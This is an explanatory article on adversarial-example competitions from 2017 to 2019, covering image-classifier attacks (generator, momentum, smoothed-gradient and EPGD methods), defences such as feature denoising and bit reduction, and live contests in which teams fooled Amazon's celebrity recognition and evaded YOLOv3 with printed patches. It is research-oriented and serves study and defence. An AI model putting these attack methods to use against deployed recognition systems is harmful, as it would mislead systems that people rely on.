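The contest entry doubles the generator's perturbation, so if the generator lowers a pixel value from 120 to 110, the entry lowers it to 100. The clip function keeps the results within the valid pixel range. The doubled perturbation is not guaranteed to work, since the generator never saw such images in training. Sharma and colleagues reasoned that any wrong label counts in a non-targeted attack, so a larger change to the original picture should only help. They did not expect doubling to suit targeted attacks, which must produce one particular label.

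### How the generator compared with momentum

The team tested three attacks on the 1,000 development images. The table gives the percentage of images that each target mislabelled.

| Target | Clean images | FGSM on one surrogate | Momentum, eight surrogates, seven steps | Doubled generator output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 3.1 | 72.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2 | 3.5 | 15.2 | 98.5 | 99.9 |
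| NASNet | 1.9 | 33.9 | 92.9 | 100 |
| Guided denoiser (first in defence, 2017) | 1.7 | 18.6 | 69.9 | 100 |
| Random resizing (second in defence, 2017) | 2.9 | 14.6 | 71.5 | 99.9 |

Both stronger attacks used the first two networks as surrogates, so their success against those networks is unsurprising. Neither used NASNet, an undefended classifier, but momentum already fooled it on 92.9% of the images. The generator's big advantage was against the two defences that alter a picture before classifying it. Two of the denoiser's four classifiers were among the surrogates, as was the single classifier used with random resizing, so these two rows mainly measure whether a perturbation survives denoising or resizing.

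The team credits the result to the extra optimisation that training in advance makes possible. Akiba suggests that the generator did well in 2017 because defenders had prepared for gradient attacks and this one looked different. The test cannot distinguish between these explanations, because the team didn't run the momentum attack beyond the time limit. In 2017, with smaller budgets and more time, the generator scored slightly below TSAIL's attack, fooling defences 76.9% of the time against 78.2%. But when one participant in that competition re-ranked the entries with a method modelled on PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages, the generator came first. Kurakin and colleagues take this as a sign that it was especially effective against strong defences.

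These are the team's own measurements, not contest scores. GeekPwn announced the final places without the scores, so the team's winning margin is unknown.

### Why classifiers saw jigsaw puzzles

Classifiers tended to label the generator's images "jigsaw puzzle", one of the ImageNet classes, whatever the original pictures showed. The generator had learned to cancel fine texture, such as a panda's fur, which left the picture flat, and to add lines that resemble the joints between puzzle pieces. Its training objective rewarded any change that raised the classifiers' loss, and Akiba stresses that nobody trained it to produce puzzles.

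The objective may explain why the generator produces this pattern. It adds up the losses of eight classifiers over all the training pictures, so it favours a pattern that works on every picture and every classifier. Thin, curved lines fit over a panda or an aeroplane equally well, and drawing them takes only a modest change to each pixel. If such lines also push all eight classifiers strongly towards the label "jigsaw puzzle", a more elaborate pattern would probably do little to improve the result.

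This explanation fits the attack's good transfer, since a network not used to train the attack has probably learned the same association from the same photographs. But that association also makes the attack predictable, so a defender can ignore the label "jigsaw puzzle" and return the second most likely class. Sharma and colleagues did this in their own defence entry.

### Targeted attacks that transfer

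Sharma and colleagues had no generator for the targeted track, so they went back to TSAIL's momentum attack. Its targeted version had not transferred in 2017, so they first ignored the time limit to find out whether more steps would help. They then tried resizing and padding the picture at random, as in DI but at every step, and smoothing each gradient with a Gaussian filter, as in TI.

The table combines their two sets of tests on the 1,000 development images. It gives the percentage of images that each target labelled as the chosen class.

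| Attack | Steps | Inception v3 | Adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2 | NASNet | Guided denoiser | Random resizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 10 | 99.7 | 87.4 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Momentum | 1,000 | 100 | 96.4 | 0.52 | 0 | 0.84 |
| With random inputs | 10 | 73.5 | 17.9 | 0.86 | 0.05 | 17.6 |
| With random inputs | 100 | 97.4 | 47.8 | 42.5 | 16.2 | 46.4 |
| With random inputs | 500 | 100 | 82.2 | 50.3 | 43.8 | 82.9 |
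| With random inputs | 1,000 | 100 | 91.7 | 71.5 | 68.9 | 90.5 |
| With smoothed gradients | 10 | 99.8 | 82.4 | 29.6 | 62.9 | 45.3 |
| With both | 10 | 98.1 | 72.7 | 45.9 | 62.0 | 58.4 |

The first two networks were surrogates, and the momentum attack produced the chosen label on them almost every time. Running it for a thousand steps did not make it transfer any better. The random resizing defence uses the same Inception-ResNet v2 as the second column, but resizing and padding the picture cut the success rate from 96.4% to 0.84%. A perturbation that depends so heavily on the exact position of each pixel is unlikely to fool a different network.

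Random inputs solve this problem slowly, because each step improves the picture for one random size and position, and the next step, which uses a different size and position, may undo some of that improvement. After ten steps, the attack reached the chosen label only 17.9% of the time even on a surrogate. After 1,000 steps, it reached 71.5% on NASNet, the only target in the table that shared nothing with the attack. The 90.5% against random resizing is less impressive, since the attack was optimised against that same defence. Ten steps took the full second that the rules allowed for each image, so 1,000 steps would have taken about 100 seconds per image, or 28 hours for a set that the program had to finish in 17 minutes.

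Smoothing worked within the limit, raising the success rate in ten steps from 0.12% to 29.6% on NASNet and from zero to 62.9% on the guided denoiser. The rate on the surrogates fell by at most five points. Adding random inputs raised the rate on NASNet to 45.9%, slightly more than random inputs alone had achieved in 100 steps. On the denoiser, the combination came within seven points of the rate that random inputs alone had achieved in 1,000 steps. It failed almost completely against two defences the team had designed itself, producing the chosen label on at most 0.15% of images.

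Before submitting this combination, the team replaced Inception v3 with a fifth adversarially trained network because it expected few defenders to rely on Inception v3. It also applied the random resizing at only about half of the steps. The figures therefore describe a close variant of the winning entry.

### Where smoothing came from and why it helps

Sharma and colleagues call the effectiveness of smoothing "unreasonable" and poorly understood. The team NorthWestSec also used it. *[读论文]CAAD-2018 Targeted Attack方向季军技术报告*, a Chinese summary of the team's technical report, describes an attack that smooths the gradient with a Gaussian filter, takes a step in the direction of its sign and then adds a small random change to the image. NorthWestSec argued that adversarially trained models have uneven gradients, with many local minima that trap an attack. In its view, smoothing removes these minima,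 and the random change helps the attack escape any that remain.

The results above count against this explanation. If smoothing mainly freed the attack from traps in the surrogate models, the attack should succeed more often on the adversarially trained surrogate. But its success rate there fell from 87.4% to 82.4%, and the large gains came on other targets. This fits the simpler explanation suggested for TI, that smoothing removes detail specific to the surrogates.

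NorthWestSec credited the method to toshi-k, a contestant from the year before. In *Kaggle NIPS Competitions 2017*, toshi-k describes smoothing the gradients in an attack on three networks, which took fifth place in the non-targeted track of NIPS 2017. This was well over a year before the TI paper, which derived the method and tested it far more widely. In the targeted track, where toshi-k came ninth, smoothing sometimes made the attack less successful, so toshi-k used it only lightly. Smoothing may have reduced success so little in 2018 because the budget was larger. An attack that can change each pixel by up to 32 can lose more precision on its surrogates and still reach the chosen class.

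### Rankings and prize money

GeekPwn published the top five in each track, along with the prize in US dollars for each place.

| Place | Prize | Non-targeted attack | Targeted attack | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16,000 | ysharma1126 | ysharma1126 | FAIR & JHU |
| 2 | 9,000 | Labmem2018 | TSAIL | TSAIL |
| 3 | 6,000 | TSAIL | NorthWestSec | ysharma1126 |
| 4 | 1,000 | NorthWestSec | Teaflow | DLight |
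| 5 | 1,000 | Teaflow | RNG | Kunlin |

The overall winner was the team of Sharma, Le and Alzantot, which entered as ysharma1126 and later released its code and trained models. It won 16,000 dollars for each of its two first places and 6,000 for a third place, a total of 38,000. GeekPwn's announcement lists the prizes and then says the winner "also took home $38,000 in special awards", which sounds like a separate bonus but is the same money. The three tracks paid out 33,000 dollars each, or 99,000 of the advertised 100,000, so there could not have been another 38,000.

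By the same count, TSAIL earned 24,000 dollars. TSAIL's supervisor, Jun Zhu, was among the experts TechNode listed as advisers and judges, but the online contest ranked programs by counting labels, so a judge had little scope to favour a team.

### Live attacks in Las Vegas and Shanghai

GeekPwn also staged CAAD as a live "capture the flag" contest, a computer security format in which teams attack one another's systems while defending their own. The first took place on 11 August 2018 at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. The organisers matched six teams at random on the spot, according to *GeekPwn 2018 Las Vegas* (2018), a press release from KEEN, the security company whose chief executive founded GeekPwn. TSAIL won, ahead of NorthWestSec and YYZZ.

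Each team had to make its opponent's classifier return a chosen label for images that the organisers assigned, without seeing the classifier or any of its outputs. Alibaba Cloud's *Against the sample attack and defense* reports that TSAIL relied on momentum and an ensemble of common networks, including Inception v4, ResNet and DenseNet. In NorthWestSec's *How to Leverage the Open Source Information*, a talk at the same event, a team member explains that the team chose its attacks for strength alone because the rules didn't limit their number or type. These attacks took so long to compute that the team managed only one or two attempts per round.

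The Shanghai final on 24 October included a commercial target, Amazon's celebrity recognition service. IYSWIM won, OWLET came second and TSAIL third. GeekPwn reports that IYSWIM's images made the service identify the event's host, Jiang Changjian, as Arnold Schwarzenegger. The winning team consisted of Yuxin Wu of Facebook AI Research and Cihang Xie of Johns Hopkins University. Xie had been on the team that devised the random resizing defence.

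Yicai Global's *Chinese Hackers Crack Amazon Code So That Anyone Can Be Arnold Schwarzenegger* describes the teams' three tasks: making recognition systems identify a spacecraft as a stone, missiles as safe objects, and Jiang as Schwarzenegger. IYSWIM was the only team to complete all three, and it broke Amazon's system within 20 minutes. The other five teams made about 90 attempts without success. Yicai Global reports that IYSWIM had six members, while GeekPwn names two. Yicai Global may have confused the size of the team with the number of teams, which was six.

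Wu told Yicai Global that he had prepared with open-source code for FaceNet, a face recognition network from Google. This suggests a transfer attack, in which the team used FaceNet as a surrogate for a service whose internals they could not see. The demonstration showed that such an attack can make a working commercial product identify someone as a chosen other person, though it showed this for only one man and one celebrity. The 90 failures suggest that the task was difficult even for specialists, and they give little support to the headline's claim that "anyone" can be Schwarzenegger.

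The result also did not show that an attacker could open a phone or a door, although GeekPwn mentioned both in its publicity. A celebrity recognition service searches a list of famous people for the best match to a picture, whereas a phone or door lock compares the person in front of its camera with one enrolled owner. The lock's maker can also require a very close match before it opens.

The paper *When George Clooney Is Not George Clooney* describes a genetic algorithm that repeatedly adds noise to a photograph and needs no access to the target model's weights. It reports success rates of 86.6% against Amazon's celebrity recognition service and 100% against a similar service from the South Korean company Naver.

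### Faces and printed patterns in 2019

GeekPwn held another live CAAD contest in Shanghai on 24 October 2019. TSAIL won with 229.77 points, according to crownless (2019), in *[图文直播]今年的极棒,看雪又来了,公益集市约起来!*, a running account on a Chinese security forum. The team scored highly in the first two rounds, which called for non-targeted and targeted attacks on image classifiers. In the third, a face recognition round, the system identified the team's picture of Huang Jianxiang as Ivanka. Its confidence was very low, but the rules counted any match as a success. The result is weaker than it sounds because a product that rejects uncertain matches would have rejected this one.

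Another challenge that day used printed paper instead of image files. The teams Hiding Cat, NISLer and TSAIL each printed adversarial patches, which audience members held in front of their chests while facing a camera. YOLOv3, a widely used object detector, failed to detect the people holding the patches, and all three teams completed the challenge.

A printed patch has to work despite the printer's colours, the stage lighting and the movements of the person holding it, none of which affects an image file. However, an attacker can make a patch far more conspicuous than a perturbation that must stay within 32 of every original pixel value. YOLOv3 was also a public model, so teams that knew the target in advance could have computed their patterns on the detector itself instead of relying on transfer from another model. The account by crownless omits the number of failed attempts and the distances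 from the camera, so the challenge showed that such a patch could work on stage but not how reliably it would work elsewhere.

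## Defences at CAAD 2018: feature denoising and coarse inputs

The generator that won the non-targeted track of CAAD 2018 fooled the two best defences of 2017 on almost every image, so entrants in the defence track could not rely on the previous year's code. The winning team, FAIR & JHU, redesigned the network and used a great deal of computation for adversarial training. The third-placed team, Sharma and colleagues, considered such training impractical on ImageNet, so they instead altered the images and passed them to existing public classifiers.

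### All-or-nothing scoring

In 2018 a defence got credit for an image only if it correctly labelled every attack's version of it, whereas in 2017 it earned a point for each adversarial image it labelled correctly. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2018) describes the winning method and calls the 2018 criterion "all-or-nothing".

Suppose three attacks each alter the same four pictures, so a defence receives 12 images. Defence A mislabels one version of each picture, so it scores 67% (8 of 12) under the old rule but zero under the new one. Defence B labels every version of two pictures correctly but mislabels every version of the other two, so it scores 50% under both rules. B therefore ranks below A under the old rule but above it under the new one.

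The new rule is closer to a worst-case test than the 2017 average was. A defence's score can't exceed its accuracy against the most effective single attack. Adding attacks can lower the score but never raise it, so scores from contests with different numbers of attacks are not comparable.

Xie and colleagues applied the scoring rule to TSAIL's guided denoiser, the winning defence of 2017, using that year's five best attacks with a perturbation budget of 32. The denoiser scored 0.04%, or about 20 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures. Two attacks, iwiwi's generator and toshi-k's smoothed gradients, caused most of the damage, and without them the score was 13.4%. The denoiser had averaged 95.3% in 2017, but against budgets of 4 to 16, so the scoring rule explains only part of the fall.

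In the 2018 contest, each defence faced 48 attacks on a secret set of ImageNet-like pictures. FAIR & JHU won with 50.6%, and TSAIL came second with 40.8%. None of the other entries, out of more than 20, reached 10%, and many stayed below 1%. The winning entry was a single network that processed each picture once.

### Noise inside the network

A convolutional network computes its class scores in many layers. Each layer produces a stack of feature maps, also called channels, which the next layer takes as input. Each feature map is a grid of numbers in which a high value marks where some pattern appears in the picture.

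Xie and colleagues compared feature maps from the middle of ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, for clean pictures and adversarial versions made with a budget of 16. High values lay mostly on the meaningful parts of a clean picture, but they also appeared across irrelevant regions of the adversarial version. In one example, the network labelled an adversarial picture of a digital clock "space heater".

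The budget limits how much each pixel can change, but not how much the features can. The disturbance grows from layer to layer because many small changes in the same direction add up. The evidence for this noise is visual, however. Xie and colleagues found it hard to compare noise levels between networks, because adding a block and retraining changes the size of all the features.

TSAIL's denoiser had cleaned the image before classification, so the classifier's layers could amplify any noise it missed. Xie and colleagues instead added denoising at several depths inside the network.

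### The denoising block

Their denoising block has three parts: an average over similar positions, a small learned transformation and a connection that adds the original features back. In symbols:

$$y_i = \frac{1}{C(x)} \sum_{j} f(x_i, x_j)\, x_j, \qquad z_i = x_i + W y_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the list of channel values at position $i$ of the feature maps, and $z_i$ is the block's output there. The first formula is non-local means, an older method for removing noise from photographs. The weight $f(x_i, x_j)$ measures how similar positions $i$ and $j$ are, and $C(x)$ normalises the result. An ordinary blur averages only neighbouring positions, while here $j$ runs over the whole map. The best version used these weights:

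$$f(x_i, x_j) = \exp\!\left(\frac{\theta(x_i)^{\top} \phi(x_j)}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad C(x) = \sum_j f(x_i, x_j)$$

The functions $\theta$ and $\phi$ are learned linear transformations, and $d$ is the number of channels. Dividing by $C(x)$ makes the weights sum to 1. A simpler version, which multiplies $x_i$ and $x_j$ directly and divides by the number of positions, worked almost as well.

Suppose that a position on a clock face gets a weight of 0.4, two similar positions get 0.3 each, and the rest get almost no weight. In one channel, all three positions have the value 4, so the weighted average is 4. In another, the attack has raised the first position from 0 to 5 and left the other two at 0, so averaging reduces the 5 to 2. If the attack had raised all three positions to 5, the average would be 5, so the method reduces only noise that differs between similar positions.

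The matrix $W$ is a 1×1 convolution, which mixes and rescales the channels at each position without using other positions. Adding $x_i$ back, called a residual connection, preserves details that the averaging would blur. If $W$ left the averages unchanged, the true value in the example would become 4 + 4 = 8 and the false one 5 + 2 = 7, so the false value would no longer be the larger one. Training sets $W$, which determines the balance between removing noise and keeping detail.

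The denoising blocks needed both the 1×1 convolution and the residual connection. Without the convolution, accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack fell from 45.5% to 36.8%. That is worse than having no denoising blocks, since the plain network's accuracy was 39.2% even under 2,000 steps. Without the residual connection, the training loss did not fall.

Most of the experiments used ResNet-152 with a denoising block at the end of each of its four stages. For the contest, the team used a related network, ResNeXt-101, with a denoising block after each of its residual blocks, the units that make up such networks.

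### Thirty attack steps for every training image

Xie and colleagues trained the whole network, including the denoising blocks, on adversarial images only. For each training picture, they chose a wrong class at random and ran 30 steps of targeted PGD towards it, with a budget of 16 and a step size of 1. The attack started from a random point within the budget in 80% of batches and from the clean picture in the rest. They then updated the network's weights once to train it to label the resulting images correctly.

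The network went through ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million training images 110 times, which required about 141 million adversarial images and 4.2 billion attack steps. Training a plain ResNet-152 this way took 52 hours on 128 Nvidia V100 graphics cards, or about nine months on a single card, and few contest entrants could have paid for that much computing.

Training with very short attacks takes much less computation but can fail completely. In *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019), Qin, Martens and colleagues varied the number of PGD steps in training on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, with a budget of 8. Networks trained with one or two steps labelled about 84% of clean pictures correctly but none under a strong attack. The training had made the loss so jagged around each picture that short attacks could not find the changes that would fool the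 network, which is a form of gradient masking. Accuracy under the strong attack was 45.9% with four training steps and 46.1% with 16. Thirty steps may therefore have been more than Xie and colleagues needed, although they trained with twice the budget and on much larger pictures.

### How much the denoising blocks added

Xie and colleagues trained ResNet-152 with and without four denoising blocks, which separates the effect of the blocks from that of the training. The table gives the percentage of ImageNet validation images that each version labelled correctly.

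| Test | Adversarial training only | With four denoising blocks | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures | 62.3 | 65.3 | 3.0 |
| White-box PGD, 10 steps, budget 16 | 52.5 | 55.7 | 3.2 |
| White-box PGD, 2,000 steps, budget 16 | 39.2 | 42.6 | 3.4 |
| Five best attacks of 2017, all-or-nothing, budget 32 | 43.1 | 46.4 | 3.3 |

Most of the robustness came from adversarial training. It accounts for about 52 of the 55.7 points in the second row, because a normally trained network gets almost nothing right under this kind of white-box attack. Xie and colleagues' smaller ResNet-101 scored 49.7% without denoising blocks. The previous best published result under the same attack was 27.9%, for a different network and a different kind of adversarial training.

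The denoising blocks improved robustness, and their extra parameters don't explain the improvement. As a control, Xie and colleagues added four blocks that contained the 1×1 convolution and the residual connection but did no averaging. These had as many parameters as the simpler version of non-local means but scored 44.1% in the all-or-nothing test, compared with its 46.2%. Blocks that averaged over small neighbourhoods scored between 43.6% and 44.4%, about the same as the control, though they did help in the white-box tests.

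It is less clear that the blocks work by removing adversarial noise. The gain is about three points in every row of the table, whereas removing noise should help more under attack than on clean pictures. The blocks seem to make an adversarially trained network a better classifier in general. They had no such effect on normally trained networks, whose accuracy stayed within 0.2 points of the same networks without the blocks. Perhaps adversarial training is a much harder task, and comparing distant parts of a picture helps with it.

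Putting a denoising block after every residual block of ResNet-152 raised the all-or-nothing score to 49.5%. Xie and colleagues report no control with the same number of blocks but no averaging, so some of this further gain may come from the added size. The contest result doesn't isolate the effect of the averaging either, because the team entered only the complete system. Its ten-point lead over TSAIL is three times the gain from four denoising blocks, so differences in training or in the underlying network probably explain much of that lead.

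### Two bits per pixel

Sharma and colleagues built their defence on five adversarially trained networks that anyone could download. Before classification, they kept only the two most significant of the eight bits in each pixel value, which left four possible values: 0, 64, 128 and 192. A value of 100, for example, became 64.

They reasoned that such coarse rounding would remove a perturbation of at most 32, but it often doesn't. An attack that raises a pixel value from 100 to 132 changes the rounded value from 64 to 128, which doubles the change. Every value from 32 to 223 can cross into a neighbouring level this way, though in only one direction, while the 32 darkest and 32 brightest values cannot cross at all. Rounding therefore erases some of an attack's changes and enlarges others. An attacker who knew about the rounding could make only the changes that survive it.

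The first version of the defence correctly labelled only 2.0% of images from the team's own generator attack. The team was entering that attack in the same contest, so the defence would have scored almost no points under the all-or-nothing rule. The team therefore added mild random noise to each image, hoping to disrupt the perturbation. It also had the defence return the second most likely class whenever the top prediction was "jigsaw puzzle", a telltale sign of the generator attack.

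The table gives the accuracy of each version on the 1,000 development images, in per cent.

| Input | Two bits | Two bits and noise | Two bits, noise and no "jigsaw puzzle" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures | 89.3 | 85.1 | 85.1 |
| FGSM on one surrogate | 73.3 | 63.1 | 63.1 |
| Momentum on eight surrogates | 39.6 | 44.2 | 44.2 |
| The team's own generator | 2.0 | 23.8 | 42.0 |

Noise improved accuracy against the two strong attacks and reduced it elsewhere. The "jigsaw puzzle" rule raised accuracy against the generator from 23.8% to 42.0% and left the other rows unchanged. The rule sacrifices almost no accuracy because real jigsaw puzzles are only one of the 1,000 classes.

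The rule corrects one known effect of one known attack, but leaves the network just as easy to fool. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that they achieved the gain only because they had perfect knowledge of the attack. An attacker could get around the rule by training a generator to favour a different class. Even against the original generator, the rule corrected only about a quarter of the images the defence had misclassified, because for most of the others the correct class wasn't in second place.

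The contest score supports this. The entry had labelled more than 40% of images correctly under each of the two strong attacks separately, but it scored below 10% against all 48 attacks together, evidently because different attacks fooled it on different images. It placed third mainly because the remaining defences did so badly.

Rounding can also make a defence look stronger in white-box tests than it is. The rounded value stays constant as a pixel value rises and then jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and doesn't show the attacker how to change the image. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, call gradients spoiled by such operations "shattered gradients". An attacker can get around this by rounding as usual when computing the scores but computing the gradient as if there were no rounding. Wiyatno and colleagues report that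 several defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018 relied on masked gradients, and that other researchers circumvented them shortly after they were accepted.

Feature denoising doesn't have this weakness. Every operation in the denoising block is differentiable, so the white-box attacks on Xie and colleagues' networks could use gradients computed through these blocks to adapt to the defence.

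### Feature denoising under stronger attacks

The white-box tests had a different limitation, because Xie and colleagues used targeted attacks with randomly chosen classes in both training and testing. Such an attack might have to make the model classify a digital clock as a zebra, while a non-targeted attack succeeds with any wrong class, such as a wall clock. Accuracy under random targets can therefore be far higher than accuracy under the worst attack within the same budget.

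Qin and colleagues, at DeepMind, ran the harder test on the published networks, using a non-targeted attack that raised the score of the strongest wrong class relative to that of the correct one. With a budget of 16, the denoising network labelled 7.5% of pictures correctly, and the network with adversarial training alone labelled 6.3% correctly. They then retrained both designs for a budget of 4. The denoising network scored 38.9% and the one without denoising 39.7%.

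The test used only 1,000 pictures, so these gaps amount to 12 and 8 pictures. A sample that small can't rule out a gain of a point or two from denoising, but the results don't support a gain of three. Changing the training had a larger effect. Qin and colleagues' own method, which penalises the network when its loss curves sharply near a training picture, reached 47.0% at a budget of 4 without any denoising blocks.

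The 7.5% is consistent with the contest's 50.6% because the 48 contest attacks had to transfer from other networks, while Qin and colleagues could follow the gradients of the network they were attacking. The contest showed that the defence was hard to fool with transferred attacks but didn't measure its worst-case robustness, so the denoising network could still serve as a target in the white-box contest of 2021.

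Qin and colleagues also question the size of the perturbation budget. At a budget of 16, their attacks produced images with visible parts of other objects laid over the original, so a person might no longer see the same thing. CAAD allowed a budget of 32. Later work on ImageNet mostly uses a budget of 4, so its results are not comparable with the contest's.

### Robust ImageNet models by 2026

Researchers now usually use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four white-box and black-box attacks, to compare robust models. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks models by their accuracy under these attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed the leaderboard's 30 ImageNet models, the newest from 2024. The top model correctly labelled 78.8% of clean images and 62.1% of images attacked at a budget of 4.

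That entry adds MeanSparse, which filters a network's features after training, to Swin-L, an adversarially trained network. RobustBench reports that on CIFAR-10, the accuracy of the leading MeanSparse model fell from 75.3% under AutoAttack to 73.1% under an attack adapted to the filter. A similar drop on ImageNet would remove most of MeanSparse's lead over Swin-L alone. As with the denoising blocks, the gain from filtering features is much smaller than the gain from adversarial training.

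*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports the strongest ImageNet result, which is not in Bunzel's review. Its network has a billion parameters and was trained on more than a billion captioned pictures from the web. It reached 83.9% accuracy on clean pictures and 71.0% under AutoAttack. The paper's last author, Cihang Xie, had led the work on feature denoising.

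The new recipe, AdvXL, reverses the computationally demanding choices of 2018. The network first trains on billions of small pictures, 84 pixels wide, under a two-step attack, then briefly on larger pictures under a three-step attack. Even so, the largest model took about 12 times as much computation as Swin-L. Data mattered a great deal. When Wang and colleagues trained only on ImageNet, doubling the size of an already large network added just 0.2 points of robust accuracy.

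AdvXL has no denoising blocks, but its vision transformers use self-attention, which is close to the blocks' main operation. Self-attention takes a weighted average over all positions, with weights that depend on similarity. Xie and colleagues had noted in 2018 that their Gaussian weights are the same as those of self-attention. Self-attention alone doesn't explain the robustness, since Wang and colleagues found that a convolutional network slightly outperformed a transformer when both were small and trained only on ImageNet. The transformer did better at a larger scale.

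*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) still used Swin-L as one of four state-of-the-art robust models. The Swin-L weights come from a project whose authors include Yinpeng Dong and Jun Zhu of Tsinghua and Yuan He and Hui Xue of Alibaba, all of whom were involved in the contests. The table gives results in per cent at a budget of 4. The attacks and test images differ, so small gaps mean little.

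| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Pictures tested | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, adversarial training | 69.2 | 39.7 | 1,000 | Qin and colleagues |
| ResNet-152 with denoising blocks | 69.7 | 38.9 | 1,000 | Qin and colleagues |
| Swin-L | 79.7 | 62.3 | 1,000 | Reznik and colleagues |
| Swin-L | 78.9 | 59.6 | 5,000 | Wang and colleagues |
| AdvXL, largest model | 83.9 | 71.0 | 5,000 | Wang and colleagues |

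Robust models are still less accurate on clean pictures, which is a serious drawback for a company whose system is rarely attacked. Bunzel found that the ImageNet models on the leaderboard were on average 8.5 points less accurate on clean pictures than normally trained networks of the same or a closely related design. The top entry was 12.2 points behind the best normal classifier.

Work in 2025 and 2026 has moved towards models that combine images with language. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) applies adversarial training to CLIP, a network that matches images with captions, and raises the budget from 4 to 8 in the last stage. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) tests AdvXL networks as the part of a language model that processes images.

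A high score under AutoAttack also doesn't mean that a model classifies images as people do. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 images on which two of four robust models confidently disagreed, then asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. The models' average agreement with people had to be 50%, because each choice matched one model and not the other. A model that classified images as people do would have scored well above that, but all four scored about 50%. The comparison is fairer for 17 other robust models that weren't used to make the images. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

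## Alibaba's 2019 challenge on product photographs and the filtering of high frequencies

Alibaba's challenge at IJCAI-19 kept the three tracks of the earlier contests, but it used photographs of products sold online and scored attackers on how little they changed each picture. The scoring affected the winning targeted attack far more than the photographs did. The fifth-placed team in the defence track filtered fine detail out of every picture, a method that works well against some attacks and hardly at all against others.

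### The photographs and the public record

The organisers promised 110,000 pictures in 110 categories, an average of 1,000 each, compared with about 1,280 in ImageNet. In the IJCAI proposal, they presented the shop images mainly as a novelty and suggested that entrants use them to train more robust defences or create better adversarial examples.

The change of data meant that entrants in 2019 had to train or adapt their own networks. The CAAD defence that came third in 2018 relied on adversarially trained ImageNet networks that anyone could download, but those have no output for a category such as "kid's jacket". Adversarial training is faster on a smaller collection, however. If the time grows in proportion to the number of pictures, Xie and colleagues' 52-hour training run on ImageNet would take about four and a half hours on 110,000 pictures.

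More than 1,000 teams registered, according to Alibaba Cloud Developer's *How Adversarial Attacks Threaten AI*. As in Alibaba's later contests, far fewer probably competed seriously. The article also describes how Alibaba's security department uses attacks commercially. It adds perturbations to captchas, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots, so that people can still solve them but image-recognition programs mostly fail.

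The organisers do not seem to have published a report on the results like the one on NIPS 2017, so it is hard to establish who won the non-targeted and defence tracks, how the defences scored and which attacks they faced. Most of what is known comes from papers by two of the teams, the winners of the targeted track and the team that came fifth in the defence track.

### A score that rewards small changes

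Wu, Gazo and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Project Gradient Descent for Ensemble Adversarial Attack*, give the scoring rule for attacks. For each picture and each target model, the score was

$$D = \begin{cases} 64 & \text{if the attack fails} \\[4pt] \dfrac{1}{299^2} \displaystyle\sum_{i,j} \big\lVert x^{adv}_{ij} - x_{ij} \big\rVert_2 & \text{if it succeeds} \end{cases}$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is the colour of the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$, given as red, green and blue values. The double bars give the length of the colour change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in these values. The final score was the average over 550 pictures and all the target models, and the lowest score won. Programs had 25 minutes, or 2.7 seconds per picture.

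Wu and colleagues mention no separate limit on individual pixels. In CAAD 2018, an attacker lost nothing by changing every pixel value by the full 32. Under Alibaba's rule, that change would score 55.4 even if it fooled every model, hardly better than the 64 for failing. But a very cautious attack also scores badly. One that changes pictures by 10 on average and succeeds 60% of the time scores 31.6. Doubling the change to 20 would improve the score to 24.4 if it raised the success rate to 90%.

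The rule also favours attacks that change few pixels. Changing all three colour values of one pixel by 10 adds 17.3 to the sum, while changing one colour value in each of three pixels by 10 adds 30. The sign function used by FGSM, PGD and the momentum attack suits this rule poorly because it changes almost every pixel value.

### The winning targeted attack

Wu and colleagues' method, EPGD, replaces the sign function with a step along the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed total length, so that pixels with weak gradients hardly change. Like TSAIL's 2017 attack, it averages the surrogates' logits, but it makes two other changes at every step.

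The first is the length of the step, which shrinks as the surrogates become more confident in the chosen label:

$$\eta = \eta_{\max} - (\eta_{\max} - \eta_{\min})\,\frac{\min(p,\, 0.5)}{0.5}$$

The probability $p$ is the weighted average that the surrogates assign to the chosen label. With limits of 1 and 100, the step length is 100 when $p$ is 0, 50.5 when $p$ is 0.25, and 1 once $p$ reaches 0.5. The picture therefore changes quickly at first and more slowly near the boundary between classes, where a long step would change it more than necessary. The program stops as soon as the picture fools all the surrogates under attack.

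EPGD also adjusts the weights of the surrogate networks after each step. It drops the networks that already return the chosen label and shares the weight equally among the rest. A dropped network rejoins the average if it later stops returning that label. Dong and colleagues had fixed their weights in advance. For budgets below 8, their 2017 targeted attack gave one network a weight of one third and another two thirds. With fixed weights, an attack can keep improving its result on a network it has already fooled while another network still returns the correct label.

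The idea of varying the step came from DDN, an attack that Rony (2019) describes in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient Based L2 Adversarial Attacks*. DDN, which was entered in a contest at NeurIPS 2018, increases the permitted change while the attack is failing and reduces it once the attack succeeds.

Several smaller measures also reduced the amount of change. The first attempts left a border of 30 or 50 pixels around the picture untouched, because the most important features usually lie nearer the centre. When the program converted its results to whole numbers, it rounded each change towards zero, so 3.9 became 3 and any change smaller than 1 disappeared. It started with gentle settings and allowed longer steps only for pictures where the attack still failed.

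| Version of the attack | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| PGD on two surrogates, in PyTorch | 41.64 |
| The same attack in TensorFlow | 41.00 |
| EPGD on two surrogates | 39.82 |
| With masks, rounding and other refinements | 38.62 |
| With a third surrogate | 34.98 |

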